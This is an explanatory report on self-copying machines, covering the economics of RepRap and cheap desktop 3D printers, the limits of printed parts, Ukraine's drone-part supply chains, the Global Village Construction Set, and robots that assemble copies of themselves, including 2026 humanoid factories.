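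A few companies make most desktop printers. The market research firm CONTEXT classes printers under $2,500 as entry-level. Its *Quarterly Industrial 3D Printer Shipments Rebound Amid Continued Record-Breaking Entry-Level Growth* (2026) reports that worldwide shipments in this class rose 26% in 2025, that Chinese companies made over 90% of them, and that Bambu Lab, founded in Shenzhen, had 37% of the market. In the first quarter of 2026, shipments were 39% higher than a year before. According to CONTEXT's *Quarterly Global Industrial 3D Printer Shipments Surge* (2026), Bambu Lab, Creality, Elegoo and Anycubic together made 88% of the entry-level printers shipped that quarter, and the class accounted for 54% of spending on all 3D printers, including industrial ones. In 2010, De Bruijn thought that RepRap's adoption could overtake that of the established industry. The cheap printers that did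 overtake it came from a new industry.

Printer prices have fallen a long way since RepRap began. Bowyer recalls in TechRadar's *The 3D printers that print themselves* that the cheapest of the first commercial printers he bought was worth £250,000. In 2010 the cheapest printer with a closed design cost about $9,900, while the materials for a Mendel cost €350. Creality's best-selling model on one large Chinese shopping site now costs 1,899 yuan, or about $270, according to *国产消费级3D打印，拿下全球9成份额* (2026) by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社.

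The average price, however, has recently gone up. Chinese exports were worth about 2,260 yuan per printer in 2025 and 2,650 in the first half of 2026. KrASIA's *Creality’s Hong Kong listing bid lays bare its retreat* reports that Creality's average price rose from 1,306 yuan in 2022 to 2,404 in 2025, while the number it sold fell from 842,000 to 742,000. Bambu Lab had brought out a faster, multicolour printer, and buyers were willing to pay for speed and convenience. Few of them seem to want the cheapest possible machine, which is what a home-made copy would have to be.

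### Why owners buy printers when they could copy them

In a 2016 Hackaday essay, a writer who had helped build one of the first Darwins in the United States argued that almost no RepRap owners print other printers. His explanation was that a factory can make and ship a whole printer for less than an owner would spend copying one.

Some of this is the ordinary advantage of mass production. Suppose the moulds for a printer's plastic parts cost $500,000. A factory that makes 100,000 printers spends $5 per printer on moulds, while someone who makes ten would spend $50,000 per printer. Printing the parts requires no moulds, so it is cheaper for ten printers but more expensive for 100,000. The factory also buys motors and circuit boards by the hundred thousand, while the home builder pays retail prices.

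An owner who prints a new printer saves money only on the plastic parts, which are a small part of the cost. Even in the third version of Snappy, which is mostly printed, bought parts make up about $176 of the $216 in materials. Creality's $270 printer costs only $54 more than the materials. To save that $54, an owner would have to order the parts, run an existing printer for several days, and assemble and adjust the new machine, and would end up with a slower printer.

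Hackaday considered people's time the most important factor. Printers of that period needed constant attention, and owners preferred to print the things they had originally wanted to make, or better parts for the printer they had. Many buyers paid $1,200 to $2,500 for a ready-made machine, when a self-built RepRap cost about $500, to avoid the work of building and tuning.

Owners lost the incentive to print part sets for sale as prices fell. A printed set for a Prusa Mendel cost about $120 in 2012, $40 to $60 two years later and as little as $10 to $20 by 2016. Bowyer had predicted that competition among owners would push the price down towards the cost of the plastic, and it did. He expected this to make parts almost free for everyone. Hackaday's writer pointed out that it also left owners with no reason to print them, since several hours of minding a machine would earn almost nothing.

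The essay claimed that only an "infinitesimal percentage" of owners made copies, but it cited no survey, and its readers disagreed about the claim. One reader had printed three printers, each better than the last, and another had built about a dozen. The writer replied that he could judge only from the people he had talked to.

Chinese print farms, businesses that fill rooms with consumer printers to manufacture goods, now provide better evidence. Tan Wenjie, who runs a Chinese 3D printing resource site, told 财联社 that there are several thousand such farms with about 300,000 printers in total, and that they keep adding machines as long as orders exceed capacity. The largest known farm has 15,000 printers. If a set of printer parts took 60 hours to print, as the calculation for Mendel suggests, this farm could print 6,000 sets a day, enough for a second farm of the same size in two and a half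 days. It has the machines, staff and cheap plastic, and print farms steadily need more printers. Yet they, too, expand by buying more printers from the manufacturers.

### What spread was the design

RepRap's supporters can reply that the aim was to get cheap printers to everybody, and self-copying was only the means. Hackaday's writer largely agreed. He called universal replication a failure but thought RepRap a great success because its designs, building methods and software had spread and improved.

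MakerBot began with RepRap's work, and Prusa's i3 was a RepRap. Because the i3's design was open, other companies were selling thousands of copies and variants by 2015. Creality's Ender 3 is a mass-market descendant of the i3. 3D Printing Industry reports that Creality shipped 4.4 million printers of all models between 2020 and 2024, almost a thousand times the 2010 population.

Many people improved the printers, mostly without pay. De Bruijn estimated in *The Viability of Open Design* that the RepRap community was doing as much innovation work as 145 to 182 full-time employees, and had spent roughly $400,000 to $500,000 of its own money on that work. Members changed the hardware more often than the software.

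Those changes often made the printer less able to copy itself. Jones and colleagues had predicted that even a poor self-copier would improve by Darwinian selection once people were freely making and modifying it. The printers did improve, but people chose designs for print quality, reliability and price. Early RepRaps had frames of threaded rod, which was easy to buy but awkward to align. Builders switched to aluminium beams and large cut plates as soon as Chinese factories sold these cheaply to individuals. Factories could copy any of the designs, so a printer could become common without printing its own parts.

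It is harder to establish whether RepRap also caused the fall in prices. A Hackaday reader argued that it did, because being able to copy a printer gave everyone a rough reference price that companies had to compete with. This is plausible for the years when a Mendel cost €350 and the cheapest closed machine nearly $10,000. Raspberry Pi's *The future of 3D printing with Dr Adrian Bowyer* states that without RepRap the whole field would be much smaller, less advanced and less open. But Stratasys's original patent on the process, filed in 1989, expired in 2009, just as the kit makers were starting, so cheap competitors would probably have appeared eventually without RepRap. RepRap gave the competitors that did appear a working design and customers who already wanted a printer.

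Later price cuts had more to do with supply chains. An industry insider told 财联社 that Chinese manufacturers now get practically all the structural materials and most of the control chips for consumer printers from within China, and that prices could not have come down otherwise. So Chinese industry as a whole can make nearly everything in a cheap printer, but it relies on a large part of a national economy to do so.

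### When copying pays

Owners copied printers when it was financially worthwhile. According to one Hackaday reader, a professionally printed set of RepRap parts cost over $1,000 around 2008, which made a working printer valuable. In 2009, MakerBot was ready to pay its customers for parts because it could not get enough of them. The reader who built about a dozen printers said that prices had since fallen so low that making more no longer made economic sense, though he planned to keep building them for himself because he enjoyed it. His printers could still do everything they had done before, so the decline in copying probably reflects lower prices and is very poor evidence of what the machines can do.

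A shortage of factory-made printers could bring back the incentive to print them at home, but it would have to be severe. Tom's Hardware's *Tariff fears caused a surge in entry-level 3D printer sales* reports that shipments rose in early 2025, when Americans expected new tariffs on Chinese printers. Apparently people hurried to buy. Printing their own would only partly have avoided the tariffs, since a home builder's motors and circuit boards often come from China too.

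The price comparison also assumes that the owner's time is valuable and that a factory is willing to sell. Those assumptions may not hold for someone on the Moon, under an embargo, or with idle robots to do the assembly, who might reasonably copy a printer even at ten times the factory price. But every builder who copied a RepRap, even in 2009, bought the motors and chips from the same economy that later sold finished printers for less. So eighteen years of use don't show what happens to a population of printers when that supply stops.

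## Field record: what desktop machines make and where they stop

Few 3D printer owners print more printers, but many print other things. What they can make depends mostly on a handful of plastics and on how well each layer sticks to the one below.

### What a good printer can do

A good enclosed printer in 2026 costs roughly $500 to $2,000 and prints objects up to 25–35 cm across. Its nozzle can move at several hundred millimetres a second, but print speed usually depends on how fast it can melt plastic. At 94 ml an hour, the rate implied by Tom's Hardware's test of the CORE One, a solid 10 cm cube would take almost 11 hours. Most parts have a sparse honeycomb inside, so they finish much sooner.

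Printed dimensions are usually within 0.1–0.2 mm of the design. That is accurate enough for a bracket or a coarse gear, but a ball bearing has to fit its shaft to within about 0.01 mm, so someone has to machine any printed part that needs such a fit.

Heat rules out many other uses. The table gives the approximate temperatures at which common printing plastics soften.

| Plastic | Softens at | Typical use | Drawback |
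|---|---|---|---|
| PLA | 60 °C | Indoor objects, models | Brittle, and sags in a hot car |
| PETG | 80 °C | Containers, outdoor parts | Less stiff than PLA |
| ABS and ASA | 100 °C | Parts near motors or in cars | Warp without an enclosure |
| Polycarbonate | 110–145 °C | Tough mechanical parts | Warps more, and needs drying first |

Printed parts are weakest between layers, because the nozzle lays hot plastic on a layer that has already cooled and the two don't fully fuse. PLA breaks at about 50 newtons per square millimetre when pulled along its layers, and often at half to two-thirds of that when pulled across them. A solid strip 10 mm wide and 5 mm thick could therefore hold about 250 kg along its layers but as little as about 130 kg across them.

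Plastic is also far less stiff than metal, though a designer can make up for this with thickness. Steel is about 65 times as stiff as PLA. The bending stiffness of a flat bar rises with the cube of its thickness, so a PLA bar that matches a steel one has to be

∛65 ≈ 4 times as thick.

The bulkier plastic part would still weigh about a third less than the steel one. Plastic can therefore replace steel in a frame with plenty of room, but not inside a compact gearbox. Plastic also bends slowly under a steady load, so a shelf bracket that holds on the first day may droop after a year.

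### The cost of one copy and of 100,000

Printing has almost no set-up cost. Suppose a plastic part weighs 50 g and takes two hours to print. The plastic costs $1, electricity and wear on the printer about $0.40, and five minutes of somebody's time $2. A machine shop might charge $200 to program and set up the job and $25 for each part. An injection moulder might charge $10,000 for a simple mould and $0.50 for each part. Real quotes vary widely, but with these prices the cost per part is:

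| Copies | Printing | Machining | Injection moulding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.40 | $225 | $10,000 |
| 100 | $3.40 | $27 | $100 |
| 100,000 | $3.40 | $25 | $0.60 |

Moulding becomes cheaper than printing at about 10,000 / (3.40 − 0.50) ≈ 3,450 copies. Printing the 100,000 copies would take one printer 23 years, or 100 printers 12 weeks, while a moulding machine that makes one every 30 seconds would take five weeks. Machining is never the cheapest option here because the example is a plastic part that a printer can make. People pay for machining when they need metal, or accuracy of a few hundredths of a millimetre.

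### Households, laboratories and the pandemic

The best-known estimate of household savings from desktop printing comes from Wittbrodt and colleagues, who in 2013 compared the cost of printing 20 objects with shop prices for similar items. They put the saving at $300 to $2,000 a year. *Realisation of Self-Replicating Production Resources Through Tight Coupling of Manufacturing Technologies* (Goudswaard, Hicks and colleagues, 2017) cites the study as showing that a printer could pay for itself in as little as four months.

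That holds only at the top of the range, which is based on the prices of expensive shop versions of the objects. Both figures also assume that the household would otherwise have bought 20 such objects a year. At the low end, each object saves about $15. A family that would have bought only five saves $75 a year, so even Creality's $270 printer would take more than three and a half years to pay for itself. Cheaper printers have shortened the payback time since 2013, but it still depends mainly on how many useful things people print.

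Laboratories have a better case for desktop fabrication, because they need odd parts in small numbers and commercial instruments are expensive. The OpenFlexure microscope, an open design, has a printed plastic body with thin hinges that move the sample in steps well under a micrometre. Because the hinges bend instead of sliding, the mechanism can move far more finely than the printer that made it. Builders still buy the camera, the lens, the light and any motors.

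The Covid-19 pandemic briefly made printing competitive for large numbers of parts, because moulds took too long to make. In March 2020, a hospital in Chiari, in northern Italy, ran short of a valve for its breathing equipment. The engineering firm Isinnova took a printer there, copied the valve within hours, and soon supplied about 100 with the help of another company's industrial printer. Prusa Research designed a face shield and gave away some 200,000. The headbands were printed, but the clear plastic sheet for the visors and the elastic for the straps were bought.

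Face shields suited printers because they only have to block splashes. The US Food and Drug Administration warned that printed masks were unlikely to filter air as well as approved ones. A respirator's filter is a mat of very fine, electrically charged fibres, which a printer can't make with a nozzle that lays down threads nearly half a millimetre wide. Even for face shields, printers were a stopgap. If a headband takes an hour to print and 30 seconds to mould, one moulding machine can replace 120 printers.

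### Spare parts and drones in Ukraine

Ukraine has used desktop printers on a much larger scale. *How volunteers with 3D printers make weapons for Ukraine* (Ostrovsky and Patin, 2026) reports that a network called the Print Army has more than 3,500 volunteers, who say they shipped over 527 tons of printed goods in a year. That is about 150 kg per volunteer, or 400 g a day. 527 tons of plastic would make the printed parts for nearly half a million Mendels.

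3D printers are also used for repairs. Ukraine's allies have given it equipment that went out of production long ago, and its forces now print spare parts they cannot buy, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine finds solution as repairs of foreign-supplied equipment become increasingly difficult* (2026). Printing suits this work because a mould is too expensive to make for a few copies of an old part.

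Drones show the limits of printing more clearly. Ukrainians near the front print drone bodies, replacement parts and accessories, and DroneXL (2026) reports that this can return a damaged drone to service within hours. Ostrovsky and Patin also filmed a volunteer with the printed casing of an interceptor drone, without any of its working parts. OSW (2025) describes how private drone assembly spread quickly after the invasion, much of it in makeshift home workshops, but these workshops mostly put together components from elsewhere. According to 3D Printing Industry, one larger producer runs a farm of desktop printers but buys its battery cells and assembles its circuit boards on an industrial machine.

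Savchii, Kostiuk and colleagues estimated how much of each class of part came from Ukrainian makers in late 2025. The figures are rough because they are based on the manufacturers' own reports.

| Class of part | Ukrainian-made share | What its makers still import |
|---|---|---|
| Airframes | 85% | Carbon fibre |
| Radio control links | 70% | Chips and many circuit boards |
| Flight electronics | 25% | Chips and most circuit boards |
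| Motors | 12% | Magnets and bearings |

Most of these "Ukrainian-made" parts come from factories rather than printers, and many airframes are carbon fibre. But as with RepRap, structural parts are the easiest to make locally, and motors and electronics are the hardest. Local firms also assemble battery packs, usually from Chinese cells.

Ukraine's drones need far more motors than home workshops could supply. A manufacturer told Defense Daily that the country made 5 million drones in 2025, which would need about 20 million motors if each had four. If Ukrainian firms supplied 12% of those motors, they would have made 2.4 million. Ukraine planned to build more than 7 million drones in 2026.

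Ukraine has a strong reason to replace these imports, because China can restrict them, and it has made progress. Defence24 puts the Chinese share of components at about 38% in 2025, down from 100% at the start of the war. In June 2026 some companies still had a share as high as 40%, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's arms makers reveal the defense sector's most critical shortage* (2026). These percentages can leave out dependence further down the supply chain. Motor-G, for example, cannot get small magnets or bearings in Ukraine, where bearing factories mainly make large ones, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine’s Motor-G Reached 80% Localization of Drone Motors*. RUSI (2025), a British defence institute, says China dominates in motor magnets, sensors and older types of chip.

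Cost is much of the obstacle to replacing Chinese drone parts. Defence24 reports that Ukraine can build drones without them, but that some domestic components would cost far more. As of October 2026, *Ukraine Cuts Chinese Drone Dependence, But Critical Gaps Remain* (Fulco) still described essential Chinese parts as hard to replace at the necessary scale and price.

This is the closest thing to a test of what people do when the supply of bought parts becomes unreliable. They replaced many imports within about four years, but mainly by building component factories, with the support of a national economy and foreign allies. Desktop printers helped with the parts that were already easiest to make.

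### What more tools add

A workshop that combines several machines can make more than any one of them can alone. Fab labs began at MIT in the early 2000s and now number more than 2,000. A typical one has printers, a laser cutter, a large router for wood, a small precision mill and an electronics bench.

Each machine does something the printer does badly. A laser cutter can cut a large flat panel in minutes, while a printer would need many hours to make one. A mill can shape wood and, if it is rigid enough, aluminium. The small mill also makes circuit boards, usually with one or two layers of tracks, by cutting copper away from a coated sheet until only the tracks remain. Flight electronics often need boards with four to eight layers, which even Ukraine's factories can make only in limited numbers. Every board also needs chips that have to be bought.

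Goudswaard and colleagues measured how much a mill adds to a self-copying printer. From 2014 to 2016, three student teams at the University of Bristol each had £600 and one academic year to improve on existing RepRaps:

| Machine | Year | Can make | Self-made share (by count, without fasteners) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mendel | Starting point | Printed parts | 38% |
| Holliger | 2014 | Milled foam test pieces | 54% |
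| Galen | 2015 | Printed and milled parts | 50% |
| Bertha | 2016 | Printed and milled parts | 73% |

The Holliger was based on the smaller Huxley, which also started at 38%. Jones and colleagues put Mendel at 48%, also excluding fasteners, so the two groups must have counted differently. The rise within the Bristol series is therefore more informative than comparing Bertha with Snappy.

Much of Bertha's gain came from milling the big pieces from fibreboard and printing only the joints. The Galen team had printed its whole frame and found that large prints were slow and often failed. Milling pushes hard on the machine, so the frame also had to be stiffer. Bertha's frame was about four and a half times as stiff as Mendel's in the one direction measured for both, and the machine cut fibreboard to within 0.11 mm. It could also change tools, clamp its stock and remove finished prints without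 help.

The mill introduced a new dependence on a bought cutting tool, a hand-held rotary tool made by Dremel. Bertha's £394 cost does not include it. Goudswaard and colleagues recognise this trade-off, and suggest that a self-copying machine should aim to make whatever is hard to buy locally, from materials that are easy to buy.

### The same printer in Hamburg and Muscat

What is easy to buy varies greatly from place to place. Omer, Kaiser and colleagues (2024), in *Designing for replicability*, built the same open-source printer twice, first in a home office in Hamburg and then in a small steel workshop in Muscat, Oman.

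In Hamburg, parts from local sellers arrived within three days and cheaper ones from abroad in about two weeks. Shops supplied the metal already cut to size, so the builder needed little skill with tools. In Muscat, foreign orders took one to two months. The aluminium bars for the frame were not sold in Oman, and shipping would have nearly tripled their price.

The workshop tried welding a frame from local steel tube instead, but the heat warped it. The workshop bolted the second frame together, which required 31 custom brackets and 370 drilled holes. That frame worked only after several more adjustments, because the design required precision of about 0.05 mm and the workshop had no precise measuring or marking tools.

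Even the printed parts were hard to get. Local printing services charged too much, and importing a printer to make a printer seemed pointless, so the researchers used a university's printer. Omer and colleagues also interviewed seven owners of small workshops. All were confident they could do the mechanical work with good drawings, but only one, a mechanical engineering graduate, could have handled every stage. Some said they would prefer a kit or a finished machine.

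Two builds are a small sample, and the same engineers directed both, but they show that builders still need an industrial supplier nearby even when the design is free. A builder in Hamburg relies on one so routinely that the dependence is easy to overlook.

### The Global Village Construction Set

The most ambitious attempt to reduce that reliance is the Global Village Construction Set, a plan for 50 open-design machines that could support a small modern community. Marcin Jakubowski, a physicist who became a farmer in Missouri, started it after repair bills for his tractor helped bankrupt him. His organisation, Open Source Ecology, says the finished set must be able to produce food, housing, fuel, cars and consumer goods anywhere in the world. It exempts "exotic imports", which include coffee, bananas and, at first, advanced chips.

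Open Source Ecology's set of 50 machines resembles a workshop that makes its own tools, which Bowyer rejected as too hard to shrink. The group's *Proposal 2012* lists a lathe, a mill, a welder, a plasma cutter, a laser cutter, a circuit-board mill and a robotic arm alongside tractors. The set also includes a RepRap.

Progress has been much slower than planned. Jakubowski's 2011 plan, discussed in the forum thread *Towards 50 GVCS Tools by 2013*, originally set a 2013 deadline for prototypes of the 50 tools. Shareable reported in the early 2010s that 12 machines had working prototypes in use and another 15 were in development. The target for completing the set is now 2028.

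Open Source Ecology's descriptions of its own progress differ. Its home page, *The Future Is Open Source*, advertises "50 machines designed", while *The 50 Technologies* warns that many are still on the drawing board. The most detailed list, *GVCS State of Completion*, has design files for 13 items, including three tractors and a house, and finished building guides for five: a tractor, a soil-brick press, a soil pulveriser, a power unit and a 3D printer.

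People have built some of these elsewhere. Open Source Ecology knows of dozens of copies. A 2025 article by Tiffany Ng, republished by the trade association FPSA, gives a figure of more than 110 within a few years of the project's start. The brick press has been the most popular. A Texan with a background in IT built one from the online plans without contacting Jakubowski, then started a business selling the bricks. This is good evidence that the documentation is enough to build from, at least for a simple machine.

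Ng puts the tractor's cost at $12,000, compared with about $120,000 for an average commercial one. The two may not be equally powerful or reliable, and the lower figure probably includes little for the builder's time. One enthusiast spent five years building versions of the tractor and its power unit.

The power unit also depends on bought parts. The 2012 parts list in Open Source Ecology's *Power Cube Bill of Materials* includes a 28-horsepower Briggs & Stratton engine for $700, a hydraulic pump for $106, and many hoses, filters and fittings. The builder mainly cuts and welds a frame from bought steel. In field use, the couplings between engine and pump wore out within a year in two versions and within hours in a third, apparently because home-made mountings did not hold the pump precisely enough.

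The set has made it possible to build a few useful machines from ordinary industrial parts, which is valuable to a farmer with a broken tractor, but it has not produced a workshop that can operate without engine factories or steel mills. Open Source Ecology now estimates that developing each machine to a competitive standard will cost about $1 million, or $50 million for all of them. Ellery estimates that a single chip foundry costs 200 times that total, which helps explain why chips are on the list of imports.

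The organisation has meanwhile put much of its effort into houses. OSHWA's *Seed Eco-Home* (2026) records that the organisation's latest house design was certified as open hardware in May 2026.

### Where the plastic comes from

Even a printer that made all its own parts would need plastic. Some owners make filament from waste with a device called a recyclebot. They wash and shred old plastic, and a heated screw melts it and pushes it through a round hole to form a thread, which cools and winds onto a spool. Students in New Zealand built the first recyclebot, which was hand-powered, but its filament was too poor for printing. Later versions make filament good enough to print with, and some are designed to be built mostly from printed parts.

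The thread has to be very even, because a printer meters its plastic by length. The volume in each millimetre is proportional to the square of the diameter, so if filament that should be 1.75 mm thick is 0.05 mm too thick, the printer lays down

2 × 0.05 / 1.75 ≈ 6%

too much plastic. Dirt can block the nozzle, and mixed plastics bond badly. Some large printers avoid the problem of uneven thread by melting shredded plastic directly.

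In 2014, Joshua Pearce, an engineer who helped develop the recyclebot, compared store-bought filament at $36 to $50 a kilogram with recycled filament at 10 cents. The 10 cents covers little besides electricity. Filament now often costs $20 or less, so an owner who sorts, washes and shreds a kilogram of bottles often saves less than $20.

Recycling also loses material. Each melting shortens the plastic's molecules and makes it weaker, and some of the plastic ends up as dirt, dust or failed prints. If a fraction y of the plastic survives each round, one kilogram can make a total of

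1 + y + y² + … = 1 / (1 − y)

kilograms of objects. At 90% recovery, that is 10 kg.

This can keep a workshop supplied with replacements for a long time, but a growing population of machines would need more plastic. The world makes some 400 million tonnes of plastic a year, and the waste could supply the machines for years. They would still depend on the refineries and chemical plants that make the plastic.

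PLA is made from plant sugar, often from maize. Microbes turn the sugar into lactic acid, and a chemical plant purifies the acid and links its molecules into long chains. A farm could grow the maize, but it would still need the chemical plant. The recyclebot was meant to shorten the list of bought parts, but it adds a motor, a heater and usually a steel screw.

### Product classes

The table is for a workshop with a printer, a small mill, a laser cutter, a circuit-board mill, and a supply of plastic, wood and copper-coated board.

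| Product | What the workshop can do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hooks, brackets, cases | Make fully | They carry small loads, stay cool and tolerate errors of 0.2 mm |
| Simple plastic spare parts | Make fully | One copy needs no mould, but somebody has to measure or model the part |
| Furniture and machine frames | Make with bought parts | The mill cuts large panels, but strong joints usually need screws |
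| Face shields | Make with bought parts | The headband is printable, but the visor and strap are bought materials |
| Microscopes | Make with bought parts | Lenses and camera sensors need optical surfaces and semiconductors |
| Electronic devices | Make with bought parts | The mill can cut simple boards but cannot make chips |
| Small drones | Make with bought parts | Bodies are printable, but motors, battery cells and electronics are not practical to make |
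| Desktop printers | Make with bought parts | Printed motors remain weak laboratory prototypes, and the heater and controls are bought |
| Respirator filters | Out of reach | The fibres are far finer than a printed thread and carry an electric charge |
| Engines and ball bearings | Out of reach | They need hard metal, heat resistance and very precise surfaces |
| Battery cells | Out of reach | They need refined chemicals, thin even coatings and a dry, sealed assembly process |
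| Strong permanent magnets | Out of reach | They need refined rare-earth metals, high-temperature processing and a magnetising machine |
| Chips and camera sensors | Out of reach | They need very pure silicon and features thousands of times smaller than a nozzle |

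## Robots that assemble robots, in laboratories and factories

A RepRap makes parts, and its owner assembles them. Other researchers have built machines that assemble copies of themselves from parts that people supply. How much such a machine achieves depends on what its parts can already do. Von Neumann warned in 1949 that if you choose parts that are too large and capable, "you lose the problem at the moment of defining it", as *From Idea to Reality* recounts.

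### Wooden blocks and model trains

In 1957 the British geneticist Lionel Penrose and his son Roger described a self-copying system of wooden blocks. The blocks came in two shapes, A and B, and sat in a channel too low for them to pass each other. Shaking the channel from side to side made loose blocks collide, but they never joined. If the channel also held an A and a B already hooked together, this pair tilted the blocks that hit it so that they hooked together too. The blocks could join as A-B or as B-A, and a pair always produced more pairs of its own kind, so each copy inherited one bit of information.

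The blocks had no motors or electronics, and the shaking supplied all the energy, so very little of the difficulty of replication lay in making the parts. But the copies were equally simple, and an A-B pair could do nothing except prompt other blocks to pair up. That was enough for Penrose, who wanted to show how the earliest life might have reproduced. *From Idea to Reality* describes his later models, which copied longer chains in a way inspired by DNA.

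A year later Homer Jacobson, a chemistry professor in New York, built a self-copying machine from a model railway. Two kinds of car ran round an oval track with sidings. The "organism" was one car of each kind, coupled on a siding. It sensed the cars going past, switched the points to divert one of each kind, and so assembled a second organism on the next siding. The sensors, switching gear and stored instructions were all inside the cars before the copying began. Jacobson acknowledged this, calling his models "simple assemblies of complex parts" and living things the reverse, and his description of the models also fits most later self-copying robots.

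### Robots that copy themselves from modules

Around 2001 Matthew Moses tried to use simpler parts. He designed a manipulator that moves along three straight axes and is made of 16 types of part that snap together. According to Jones and colleagues, it could build a copy of itself given enough parts, but its structure was not stiff enough and it needed outside help to finish.

Stiffness matters here because a machine has to push a snap-fit part until it clicks, and the push bends the machine as well. If a joint at the base of a 300 mm arm gives by 0.2 degrees, the other end moves by

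300 × tan 0.2° ≈ 1 mm,

which could easily make a part miss its socket. A set of 16 types that adds up to a working machine must also include something to drive it, so ready-made motors were presumably among them.

Gregory Chirikjian's group at Johns Hopkins University needed less help during assembly but used larger parts. In 2002, eight groups of students on a one-semester course designed remote-controlled robots to assemble copies of themselves, under rules that encouraged them to keep each supplied subsystem simple. Jackrit Suthakorn then built a robot that followed painted lines between three fixed assembly stations. The next version assembled a copy in 135 seconds. *An autonomous self-replicating robotic system* (Suthakorn, Cushing and Chirikjian, 2003) called it the first fully autonomous self-replicating robot.

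The robot built its copy from four parts. Freitas and Merkle report more than 20 trials, a few with slight gripping errors because someone had placed a part badly. Jones and colleagues call the robot semi-autonomous. It needed no remote control, but its parts had to be in known positions. Since the finished copy could drive, find parts and pick them up, its motors, sensors, controller and batteries must already have been inside the four parts.

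The 135-second copying time is therefore a poor guide to how fast robots could multiply. If every copy began copying immediately, one robot would become 67 million in just under an hour. They would use up about 270 million ready-made parts, and the time needed to manufacture those parts would limit the rate.

Suthakorn and Chirikjian, of the Baltimore group, wrote that a truly self-replicating robot would have to assemble all its own subsystems from the most basic components, and they started with the control circuit. Their students built devices that copy a circuit by inspecting the original, without the separate description that von Neumann's machine carries. Lee and Chirikjian (2007) later built a prototype robot that assembled six subsystems into a working copy. They argued that designers should use many simple parts instead of a few complex modules.

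With Moses, they later turned this argument into a score:

D = (C<sub>min</sub> / C<sub>max</sub>) × (C<sub>total</sub> / C<sub>ave</sub>) × (1 / C<sub>ave</sub>).

C<sub>min</sub> and C<sub>max</sub> are the complexity of the simplest and the most complex part, C<sub>ave</sub> is the average, and C<sub>total</sub> is the sum for all parts. The middle factor is the number of parts. A robot with a total complexity of 600 that assembles its copy from six equal parts scores 1 × 6 × 1/100 = 0.06. With 60 equal parts, it would score 1 × 60 × 1/10 = 6, a hundred times as much. A single very complex part greatly lowers the score because it makes the first factor tiny.

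### Cubes, tiles and lattice blocks

In 2005 Victor Zykov, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Cornell University built a robot from identical plastic cubes, each about the size of a fist. Each cube has two halves that swivel against each other along a diagonal, so a stack of cubes can bend like an arm. The stack picks up loose cubes and piles them into a second stack. The first stack cannot reach over another of its own height, so the unfinished copy bends down to help complete itself. Copying takes 2.5 minutes, according to Assembly Magazine.

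Weiss reports in Science News that each cube contains a microprocessor, a motor and electromagnets. Each cube is therefore a small robot with a single joint, and the copying consists of stacking cubes. According to The Engineer, the cubes also drew their power from the table, and the experimenters had to supply new ones. Lipson answered this sort of criticism by saying that self-replication is a matter of degree. He and Zykov also thought that a robot on Mars with spare cubes could repair itself by replacing a broken cube, or rebuild itself for another job.

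The same year, an MIT group reported a machine that did not need its parts in known places. *Machines making other machines* (2005) presents this as the main advance, since most earlier robots depended on someone laying out the parts. Electronic tiles drift on a cushion of air and collide at random, and a short string of them latches onto the tiles needed for a copy. Like Penrose's blocks, the tiles reach the copy without being placed there, but each tile has its own electronics to control whether it holds on or lets go.

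Later work at MIT used somewhat simpler parts. *Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms* (2022), by Amira Abdel-Rahman, Neil Gershenfeld and colleagues, describes robots that are short chains of standard lattice blocks and that build with the same blocks. A robot grips a block, crawls like an inchworm along the structure it is building, and clicks the block into place. The lattice corrects the robot's position at every step, which avoids the problem Moses had with an arm that bends. The blocks also carry power and data, so the structure needs no separate wiring.

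The same robots can build a structure, a larger robot or another robot like themselves, and software calculates when extra robots would save time. Most of the blocks are simple frames, but the ones that move contain motors and electronics that the robots cannot make. The group planned large swarms only in simulation, and Gershenfeld said at the time that a fully autonomous system was still years away.

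### UBTECH's plant in Liuzhou

Companies now use the phrase "robots build robots" for commercial factories. The Chinese company UBTECH applies it to a plant in Liuzhou, in southern China, that began production on 12 September 2026. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot mass-production plant put into operation in Liuzhou, China* (2026) gives a capacity of 10,000 industrial humanoids a year, with one leaving the line every ten minutes. At that rate, a year's output would take about 1,670 hours, or 208 eight-hour shifts.

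The plant's capacity is far above UBTECH's recent sales of full-size humanoids. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) reports that the company sold 16,123 humanoids in the first half of 2026, but only 921 were full-size. At the advertised speed, the new line could make 921 robots in 19 shifts.

UBTECH says that two of its humanoid models, the Cruzr Y1 and Cruzr S2, take goods off pallets, stack them, load them and carry them around the plant (曹, 2026, *Weltweit erste intelligente Fabrik für humanoide Roboter nimmt die Produktion auf*). Gasgoo adds that they do this together with human operators. Final assembly uses collaborative robots (arms designed to work safely near people), driverless vehicles, rotating worktables and power-assist manipulators. A power-assist manipulator normally takes the weight of a heavy part while a person steers it, so people very probably do some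 of the final assembly.

None of these accounts describes a humanoid assembling another humanoid. The humanoids fetch and carry, while people and more conventional machines join the parts. Kanchwala (2026), in *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory*, also reports that every finished robot goes through more than four hours of tests. Since the plant makes six robots an hour, it would have to test at least 24 at a time.

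Kanchwala and Gasgoo describe assembly, testing, storage and transport at the Liuzhou plant, but do not describe it making motors, battery cells or chips. UBTECH may well design its own joints, as several humanoid companies do, but the plant is an assembly hall of 14,000 square metres.

### XPENG and Agile Robots

XPENG, a Chinese maker of electric cars, started a production line for its IRON humanoid robot on 8 September 2026. Xinhua's *XPeng starts humanoid robot production line, targets mass production by year-end* (2026) reports that the first robot went through automated final assembly and walked off the line. The industry usually assembles its robots partly by hand, but XPENG says it has automated more than 80% of the "core" manufacturing processes. People presumably do the rest. XPENG decides which processes count as core, so the figure is as hard to interpret as the share of its own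 parts that a printer can make when the counting rules aren't given.

However, IRON robots do not build other IRON robots. Ordinary automation designed for one product assembles the humanoids, which will then work elsewhere. Faisal (2026) reports in *XPeng's IRON Humanoid Is Heading to the Factory Floor* that the first units will greet customers in XPENG's car showrooms. By late November, the company had moved the start of mass production from the end of 2026 to January 2027.

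Agile Robots, a Munich company with a plant in nearby Fürstenfeldbruck, divides the work differently. Robots assemble other robots on its production lines, but people still do the hardest jobs, including the hands and final assembly, according to *Inside The European Factory Where Robots Are Building Robots* (Koetsier, 2026). *Wende bei humanoiden Robotern* (Ciupek, 2026) also reports that people do the final assembly, in the caption to a photograph of a person fitting together a humanoid's upper body. The company's larger humanoid, Agile ONE, was in series production by November 2026, according to *Milliardenbewertung* in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung.

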